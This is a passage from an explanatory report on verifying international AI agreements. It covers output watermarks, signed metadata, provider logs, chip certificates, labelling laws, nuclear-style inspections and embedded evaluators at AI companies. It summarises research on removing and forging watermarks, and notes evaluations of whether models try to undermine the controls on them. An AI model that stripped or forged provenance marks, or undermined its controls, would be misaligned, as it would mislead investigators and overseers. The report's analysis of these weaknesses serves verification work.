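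The possibility of hidden data centres affects how much precision is worth seeking at declared sites. A hidden data centre with 5,000 chips, which satellites might miss, could do as much computing as an error of five percentage points would leave unexplained across ten declared sites with 10,000 chips each.

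## Tracing an output back to a model

The output of a hidden data centre may end up in public. Suppose a rival government finds several hundred similar articles online and suspects that a company wrote them with a model it never declared. The government can collect the articles without an inspection, but it will find it harder to show what produced them.

Researchers and companies have published four ways to link an output to its source. A developer can place a statistical watermark in the text or image itself, or attach a signed note to the file. A provider can log its models' outputs and search the log later. The chip that computes an answer could also issue a certificate linking the answer to the question and the model. Watermarks and signed notes are now common in consumer products, and large providers keep logs for a month or more, but nobody yet offers the certificates.

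### How a watermark gets into a text

A language model scores every possible next token, and a text watermark changes how the program running the model picks one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes the best-known early design. Before each choice, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token.

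The effect depends on how freely the model can choose the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". If the two words have equal scores, only "grey" is green and *δ* is 2, the chance of "grey" rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* leaves almost no choice. If the model gives "Mathematica" a 99.9 per cent chance, and the word is red while every alternative is green, the chance falls only to 99.3 per cent. The watermark therefore builds up where the wording is flexible and has little effect on facts, sums or most computer code.

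The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position and counts the green tokens, *G*, among all *T* tokens. If *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary, the score is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. With half the vocabulary green, 200 unmarked tokens should include about 100 green ones. A count of 140 gives a *z* of 5.7, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts. If editing reduced the count to 122, *z* would be 3.1, below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for most of their discussion. That threshold wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. A 200-token text needs 129 green tokens (65 per cent) to reach it, but a 50-token text needs 40 (80 per cent), so short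 texts are much harder to identify.

Green lists distort the model's choices slightly. If one word has a 90 per cent chance and the only alternative has 10 per cent, a *δ* of 2 lowers the 90 to about 83 per cent on average over all possible keys. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), by Dathathri, See and colleagues, presents Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which can avoid this distortion. In its simplest form, the program draws two candidate words using the model's own probabilities. The key and the preceding words assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the program chooses the candidate with the higher digit, breaking ties at random. Because the digits are random, the word with a 90 per cent chance is still chosen 90 per cent of the time on average.

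When the two candidates differ, the winner's digit is 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time in unmarked text. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, both candidates are usually the same and the contest makes no difference. The full system runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament, and the detector looks for an unusually high average of the digits. Anthropic uses a version of this method and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Google also tested the watermark with some of its chatbot's users, who rated marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones.

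Images have more room for a watermark, because many small changes to the pixels are invisible. A program spreads a faint pattern across the picture, and a matching detector looks for it. The pattern can survive a screenshot, which loses the original file's metadata.

### Marks in use by December 2026

Google announced SynthID for images in August 2023 and extended it to text and video the next year, according to the trade publication PPC Land. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. OpenAI added SynthID to its images that month and to supported audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

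Text watermarking was adopted more slowly. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carried a watermark by early December 2026, though the mark may be unreliable for six older ones when customers change certain settings. In October, OpenAI announced a method called textGrain. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and to let customers elsewhere who build on its models turn the mark on.

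OpenAI published test results for its text watermark detector, with a target of 1 per cent false alarms. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

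Access to the detectors is limited. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, while Anthropic admits regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and some others to a private preview. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people who receive marked content cannot check it. A rival government would object that it had to send the suspicious articles to the company it suspected and trust the company's answer.

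### What a positive result is worth

Suppose investigators scan one million texts, of which 5 per cent carry a watermark. The detector finds 90 per cent of the marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Unmarked | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 54,500 |

More than one flag in six is wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one unmarked text in 100. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common marked texts are. If only 0.1 per cent of the million texts are marked, the detector correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990, so 92 per cent of the flags are wrong.

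With a stricter threshold, the detector would flag fewer unmarked texts by mistake but miss more of the marked ones. At the false-alarm rate of three in 100,000, it would wrongly flag about 30 of the 950,000 unmarked texts. A teacher checking one essay, a platform scanning millions of posts and a government preparing an accusation would reasonably choose different thresholds.

Detectors that work without a watermark face the same trade-off. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four programs that look for habits typical of AI writing. Only one, Pangram, kept false alarms to 0.5 per cent or less and still identified AI text accurately. Its measured error rates were close to zero, but a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would still mean 4,750 false flags in the example. Distinguishing AI writing from human writing also doesn't establish which company's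 model wrote the text.

Investigators can get stronger evidence by testing many texts from one source. If a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate flags ten of 50 articles from a network of accounts, chance is an implausible explanation, because false alarms alone would produce ten or more flags in fewer than one in ten billion such batches. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but articles that share a template or quote the same document could all trigger the same mistake. Investigators who test thousands of networks must also expect some odd results by chance.

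Even a correct flag is far from enough to prove a case against a state or company. Anthropic's mark doesn't identify a user or organisation, and it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A ministry's own speech would carry the mark if an official had used Claude to translate it. If the company in the example sells its model to the public, marked articles show that somebody probably used the service, but not that the company broke an agreement or that the customer was working for a government.

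The detector's result might not show which model produced an output. Anthropic says its detector estimates whether Claude was involved, but doesn't mention which version. If the company used one key for all its models, an approved model and an undeclared one would leave the same mark. A company that wanted to hide a model would presumably leave that model's output unmarked.

### Missing marks and forged marks

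Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark quickly. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words had changed. Longer text can make up for some of the loss. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues found that after people had thoroughly reworded marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a length few social media posts reach.

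Deliberate removal has also worked on image watermarks. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) won a removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, removing 95.7 per cent of the invisible watermarks with a negligible effect on picture quality.

Theory suggests that better engineering can't entirely prevent watermark removal. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without noticeably degrading the output. The paper proves that no strong watermark can exist if the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original, and has a way of making changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead to many other good answers. The proof covers both secret and public detectors, and the attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one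 that wrote the text. In tests, the researchers removed the watermarks of three published text schemes with only minor loss of quality.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them doubtful. Automated judges of quality were right only 77 per cent of the time, and every text kept traces of its origin after hundreds of changes. Automated attempts removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases, but this fell to 10 per cent when human reviewers checked that the text was still good. However, the experiments used older models, and Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become more realistic as models improve.

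The proof doesn't rule out weaker watermarks that stop people who make little effort to remove them, and Zhang and colleagues accept that these can be useful. Such watermarks are more useful to a newspaper than to a treaty verifier, whose opponent could have months to work on the problem and a great deal to lose.

A missing mark is weak evidence of where a text came from. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected, its author may have removed the mark, or another company's model or a person may have written it. A regime that cleared all unmarked text would reward those best at removing marks.

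A forged mark can also put the blame on someone who had nothing to do with the text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev report that they could both forge and remove leading text watermarks for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80 per cent. They tested research schemes, so the figure doesn't show how well the commercial watermarks of 2026 resist forgery. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) includes difficulty of forgery among its criteria for judging text marks.

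When one government accuses another, a forged mark is probably more dangerous than a removed one. Investigators who find no mark can keep looking, but a third party that wanted an agreement to collapse could plant a convincing mark to start a dispute between the two sides. Evidence that a mark is hard to remove does not show that it is hard to forge, since a scheme can resist removal and still be easy to copy.

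### Signed notes attached to files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed notes in a file's metadata. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* puts the group's membership at more than 6,000 by early 2026, counting affiliates. A note, called a Content Credential, can record which program made a picture, when, and what other programs later did to it. The program's maker signs the note, which includes a hash of the content, so anyone can detect a change made to the picture without a new signed entry.

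A signed note can hold far more detail than a watermark, and a false match by chance is practically impossible. But the note is easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing, reformatting or screenshotting an image can remove or break it. The company therefore adds a SynthID watermark to the same images, so that some evidence survives if the note doesn't. Its public checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds neither. The notes also don't help much with the articles in the example, because text copied from a chat window doesn't carry any file metadata with it.

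As with signed model files, the signature shows who vouched for the record, but the record may still be wrong. In September 2025 the camera maker Nikon suspended its picture-signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image that wasn't an authentic photograph. Under an agreement, the AI company could sign all of the approved model's outputs and leave the undeclared model's outputs unsigned.

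### Searching the provider's log

A provider can also store its models' answers and compare a suspicious text with them. This works better than a watermark on edited text, because a search can look for similar meaning as well as identical words. For the 2023 paper *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues built a database of 15 million answers from one model and had another program reword some of them. The search detected between 80 and 97 per cent of the reworded texts, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human writing.

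The company in the example answers 100 million requests a day, so it would fill a database of that size in under four hours. It could store the answers easily, since at 300 tokens an answer and about four bytes a token, a day's output takes up 120 GB. But a month's log would hold 3 billion answers, 200 times as many as in the experiment, so a text that didn't come from the company's model would be more likely to resemble one of them by chance. The company would need a stricter standard for a match, which would miss more of the edited texts.

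Unlike a watermark, a log can show which model wrote the text, when, and for which account. This makes logging the most useful of the four methods for investigators, but also the most intrusive for customers. Storing hashes instead of readable text would better protect customers' privacy, but a hash can match only an exact copy of the text.

Existing logs are short-lived. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of having their content stored. Google's cloud service keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Investigators who found the articles four months after publication would probably be too late.

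The provider also controls the log, so although an honest provider could use it to identify a customer who had broken the rules, a dishonest one could delete the relevant entries. Handing over a hash of the log in advance would expose later deletions, but not answers the provider never logged.

### Certificates from the chip

A per-output certificate would take the statement out of the company's hands. It would extend the attestation that some chips already provide. Approved software in the chip's protected area would hash the question and the answer as well as the weights, and the chip's signed report would include all three hashes. Anyone who knew the hash of the approved model could then check that this model had given this answer to this question, without seeing the weights. (A cryptographic proof supports a similar claim by mathematics, without relying on the chip.)

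No large provider offers such a certificate, and Ansari estimates that the idea needs five to ten years of research and development. The closest existing examples Ansari found are at Anthropic and Google, which sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own services can recognise it when a customer sends it back. These signatures don't cover the whole path from question to answer. Of 12 combinations of attacker and skill level, Ansari judged the certificates adequate against none, partly adequate against six, inadequate against three and irrelevant to three.

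One unsolved problem is how to verify the software. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier trusts a chip's system software, it still needs a way to confirm which code ran and where the model and data were, despite attempts to disguise them. If the code inside the protected area could pass the question to a different model and return its answer, the certificate would be genuine but misleading about which model produced the answer.

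A certificate relies on hashes, so it also stops matching if somebody changes one word of the answer, and nothing in the text identifies the certificate. Certificates would mainly help a company that wanted to prove where an answer came from. The company couldn't use them to prove that it had not written the suspicious articles, because it might have written them without requesting certificates.

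| Method | What a genuine match shows | After editing | Main risk of a wrong conclusion | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Watermark** | A provider's model was probably involved | Weakens; may survive light changes | Chance matches and forgery | In wide use for images, newly so for text |
| **Signed note** | The signer vouched for the file's history | Breaks unless the editing program signs the change | A misused key or a false statement by the signer | In wide use for files |
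| **Provider's log** | The provider recorded a similar answer | Can survive rewording | Accidental similarity, or a log the provider has altered | Kept for weeks or months, mainly to detect abuse |
| **Chip certificate** | A known model gave this exact answer | Fails after any change | A compromised chip or misleading software | Research only |

### What the labelling laws require

The EU is a major reason for the recent spread of text watermarks. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New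 AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The law requires methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found no specific guidance on how well existing text watermarks met those criteria. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, now fills some of this gap. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed it as adequate. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

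The code requires signatories to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens and to forbid users from removing the mark, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended that limit by saying that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts. OpenAI's detector missed about one in five marked 200-token psychology passages. The code also requires detectors to work with one another from 2 February 2027, according to PPC Land.

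China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require online services to add visible labels in many cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

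The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules. The act, which doesn't cover text, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the AI system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier, so the act comes closer than the other laws to requiring a record of which model made something.

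All three sets of rules mainly serve people who read, watch or buy things. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, quotes the European code's aims as improving the internal market and encouraging the use of trustworthy AI. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival government would worry about most. A provider's duties also concern what it puts on the market, so a company could use a model it kept to itself to break an arms agreement without breaking a labelling law.

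An agreement could still use the watermarking systems that the laws have led companies to adopt. Companies now run these systems on a large scale, and the watermarks' error rates will become better known. But fining companies that forget to mark their chatbots' answers gives little assurance that a government has not told a laboratory to leave the mark out.

### Models that anyone can run

The European rules apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties, but not from Article 50. The developer can therefore be required to supply a marking feature, but has no control over a copy on somebody else's machine. The program that picks the tokens normally adds the text watermark, and whoever runs the model chooses that program. Watermarks in the weights identify the model file but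 don't appear in the model's outputs.

Gu, Li and colleagues tried to close this gap in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) by training models to write watermarked text themselves, so that the mark no longer depended on the program. The models lost this ability after further training on ordinary text, which is common with downloaded models.

California requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered its system so that it can no longer add the disclosure. This gives businesses a reason to comply, but revoking the licence doesn't delete the licensee's copy of the model. More broadly, Ansari points out that logs, customer checks and similar controls at large cloud providers don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. If the articles in the example carry no mark, they could have come from the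 company's undeclared model or from anyone running a downloaded model on a few chips.

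## Organising inspections

An unmarked article may make a rival government suspicious, but inspectors have to visit the company's data centre to find out what runs there. They also have to visit to check the seals, because a broken seal is useless until someone examines it.

The timing of visits matters as much as their number. If inspectors come on fixed dates every three months, the company can fit a forbidden 60-day training run between two visits. If they instead have the same small chance of coming on any given day, and average four visits a year, the chance that they arrive during the run is

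1 − (1 − 4/365)^60 ≈ 48 per cent.

Twelve random visits a year would raise it to 87 per cent.

The IAEA also calculates its chance of catching an event from how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. A seal makes the evidence last longer, because inspectors can still find the seal broken months after the run.

### Types of inspection and notice periods

Nuclear inspectors make several kinds of visit, which differ in what they may examine and how much warning the state gets.

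| Visit | Purpose | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine inspection** | Compare reports with records and check the declared material | One week, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent |
| **Short-notice random inspection** | Make routine checks on a date the operator can't predict | Shorter than for an ordinary routine inspection |
| **Unannounced inspection** | Make routine checks without warning | None |
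| **Special inspection** | Settle doubts that routine inspections and the state's explanations have left open | Follows consultation with the state |
| **Complementary access** | Look for undeclared material, or settle questions about a declaration | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site |

On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to points in the plant that the agency and the state have agreed beforehand. The rules also cap the total inspection effort. For a plant with plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30√*L* inspector-days or 450, whichever is greater, where *L* is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput in kilograms. The cap is 1,500 inspector-days a year for a plant with 2,500 kg and 3,000 for one with 10,000 kg. The owner of a data centre would probably want a similar limit before agreeing to surprise visits.

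Two plants can pass the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice, a trick inspectors call borrowing. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at once or arriving at short notice. The company in the example might similarly truck in 500 chips from another site to cover a shortage. Moving and connecting that many would probably take days, so 24 hours' notice might be short enough to stop it.

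Changing software is much faster. In two hours the company could stop a forbidden job, delete the files and load the approved model, and even an unannounced inspector needs time to get from the front gate to the machines. Surprise inspections are therefore better for checking how many chips a company has than for checking what the chips were doing. To check their use, inspectors need records that the company can't rewrite.

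### Committing to records before a visit

Operators of nuclear fuel plants provide such records through mailbox declarations. They send their operating data to a "mailbox" almost as soon as the work happens, before they know when inspectors will come, and cannot revise the entries afterwards. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the latest entries with what is in the plant. An operator who wants to hide a transfer has to enter false data and hope that no inspector comes while the entry can still be checked against the plant.

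A few random inspections can deter cheating on every transfer, because inspectors might check any given transfer. If an operator falsified its entries on one day in ten, and each inspection fully checked one day, four inspections a year would have a 34 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry, and twelve would have a 72 per cent chance.

A data centre could deposit a hash of each day's job log in a mailbox and keep the log itself private. Lim and Yong's rule that an operator must commit to its records before anyone draws a sample works the same way, as does Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. But a mailbox only commits the operator to what it declared, which may be false. Inspectors at a fuel plant can check an entry by measuring the item it describes, whereas at a data centre they would have to re-run the job.

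### How Iraq changed safeguards

Mailboxes and routine inspections test whether a declaration is correct. Before 1991, nuclear safeguards did little to test whether declarations were complete. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had declared its nuclear material and received regular inspections. After the Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors had checked declared material for years, but it was in buildings that their agreement with Iraq did not have them inspect.

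The agency first tried to make better use of the powers it already had. In 1991 its staff sent the governing board proposals on special inspections and on the design information that states provide about their plants. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, which was supposed to take two years. The programme separated steps that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited, from steps that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

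A state that adopts the protocol has to declare much more, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. It also has to give inspectors complementary access, within limits. According to the IAEA, they may not set out to verify everything in the wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically". At nuclear sites they can choose places to check for undeclared material, but at many other locations they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. If a state can't provide access, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

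The protocol greatly affects what the agency can conclude. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, and was still looking into possible undeclared activities in another 61. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. The agency therefore needs the right to look for undeclared work to reach the stronger conclusion, but using that right can take years.

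The company's data centre could have an undeclared hall next door, as Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site did. Inspectors who could visit only the declared racks would never see it, however good their seals were. They would need a right to enter undeclared areas when, for instance, the site's electricity use didn't match what its declared chips would use.

### Managed access and its limits

Wider access makes it more likely that an inspector will see something secret. The Additional Protocol deals with this through managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety, security or information that would help others build weapons. The arrangements must still let the agency give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

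Inspections of uranium enrichment plants show how such a compromise can work. For plants that declare enrichment of no more than 5 per cent, the IAEA has a special type of inspection that lets inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take samples, and attach or check seals. This can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level without showing the inspectors how to build a centrifuge.

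Managed access would also suit a chip count. The company could turn off its screens and hide its network layout while inspectors chose which racks to open, read the serial numbers and checked the seals. The inspectors wouldn't see any model weights, because weights aren't visible on a chip. Managed access is much harder when inspectors want to know which model is running, so audit designs put the model on guarded computers and release only a short result.

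How much inspectors need to see is partly a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. Neither figure came from a technical calculation, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

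Daley thinks AI could trap negotiators in a cycle of suspicion. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the same software that finds a forbidden training run might also be used to infer a laboratory's research schedule from routine reports. The inspected state also has to worry about what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

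Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than have to trust them to ignore whatever else they saw. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state.

The argument for the loop rests on history and theory, but some history counts against it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Two rivals that badly want an agreement can evidently tolerate a good deal of intrusion, though it is harder to inspect a data centre than a truck without learning its owner's secrets.

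### What past treaties suggest

That example comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They used a dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dated 1959 to 2015. They sorted inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those from an organisation the treaty creates, and those from an existing organisation.

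In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used an organisation's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say multilateral treaties do this more often because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and because a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

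The researchers also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other. A permanent organisation can build equipment that works all year, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals or the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear explosions under the test ban treaty. For AI, the researchers infer that continuous monitoring of computing should come first, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

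This inference is reasonable but fairly weak. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it gives the ratio without the rates behind it. It compares the kinds of monitoring in treaties, not how well they worked. The treaties also cover different things, and monitoring a nuclear plant that runs for forty years may need permanent cameras regardless of who employs the inspectors, while counting missiles may not.

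In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty demands a visit to a place where it suspects another of cheating. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states historically haven't used this right when the suspected violator was backed by a great power. They suggest that an unexplained reading from a computing meter should automatically trigger a visit, so that no government has to make the accusation. However, they give no figures on past challenges. An automatic trigger would also need accurate meters. If an inspectorate checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would make 120 unnecessary visits a year.

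### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of inspection. At data centres, inspectors would check the size of the site and its hardware. At chip factories, they would check how many chips the factory makes and whether the chips follow agreed designs. At AI developers, they would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code.

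Visits to developers would come closest to establishing how a company made its model, but they would also expose the most about the company. Interviews with employees could uncover a project that left no trace at the declared site, which no seal could do. Wasil and colleagues suggest holding these interviews regularly and in person, since a determined government could otherwise stop a worried employee from contacting the inspectors.

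Counting chips could begin much sooner than the more technical checks. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to Scher and Thiergart's paper, suggests that international inspectors could count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. The equipment could plausibly be ready that soon, but the inspectors would still need legal rights, training and an organisation to employ them. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA took six years to produce a model agreement giving its inspectors wider access.

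There is less agreement on who would employ the inspectors. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China with a jointly run technical secretariat, which would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for managed access when something looked wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for many countries, modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and oppose giving the work to the IAEA. Judging by their figures, Daley's arrangement would be unusual, since pairs of states have nearly always sent their own inspectors. A secretariat would help if a third country hosted many of the chips, but two rivals might trust it less than their own inspectors.

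### Evaluators inside AI companies

No AI inspectorate exists, but in the second half of 2026 two leading developers let outsiders work inside their offices. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive this access.

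Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Under the publication terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

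Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies.

Critics want more independence than that. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

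METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

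A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A rival government is unlikely to be shown evidence that is withheld from a friendly parliament.

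OpenAI chose several narrower assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four have different tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
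- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are stricter than Anthropic's terms for METR's risk assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

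*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an unusual rule for Apollo's interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

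| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Roughly that of the company's own risk team | Limited to each assessor's task |
| **Independence** | No payment from Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories for risk assessments; any non-public information in the November report | Confidential information; Apollo's terms bar redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable |
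| **Purpose** | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Test alignment, monitoring and the company's own evaluations |

Neither arrangement would verify a treaty. The companies invited the evaluators, set the terms and could presumably end the visits, whereas a treaty would legally oblige a state to let inspectors in. The evaluators study whether models behave safely and whether the company would notice if they didn't, but they don't check that the approved model is the one running or that every chip is accounted for. They also have no right to search a building that the company hasn't disclosed.

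They also depend heavily on equipment and records that the company provides. This is acceptable if the company is honest and wants a second opinion. A treaty inspector would need independent equipment, because the records might be false.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove or disprove them. This would bring evaluators a little closer to inspection because it resembles a declaration followed by a check, although the claims would concern a model's behaviour, not where it runs. Apollo Research also warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers pay little attention to the findings.

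### How many inspectors it might take

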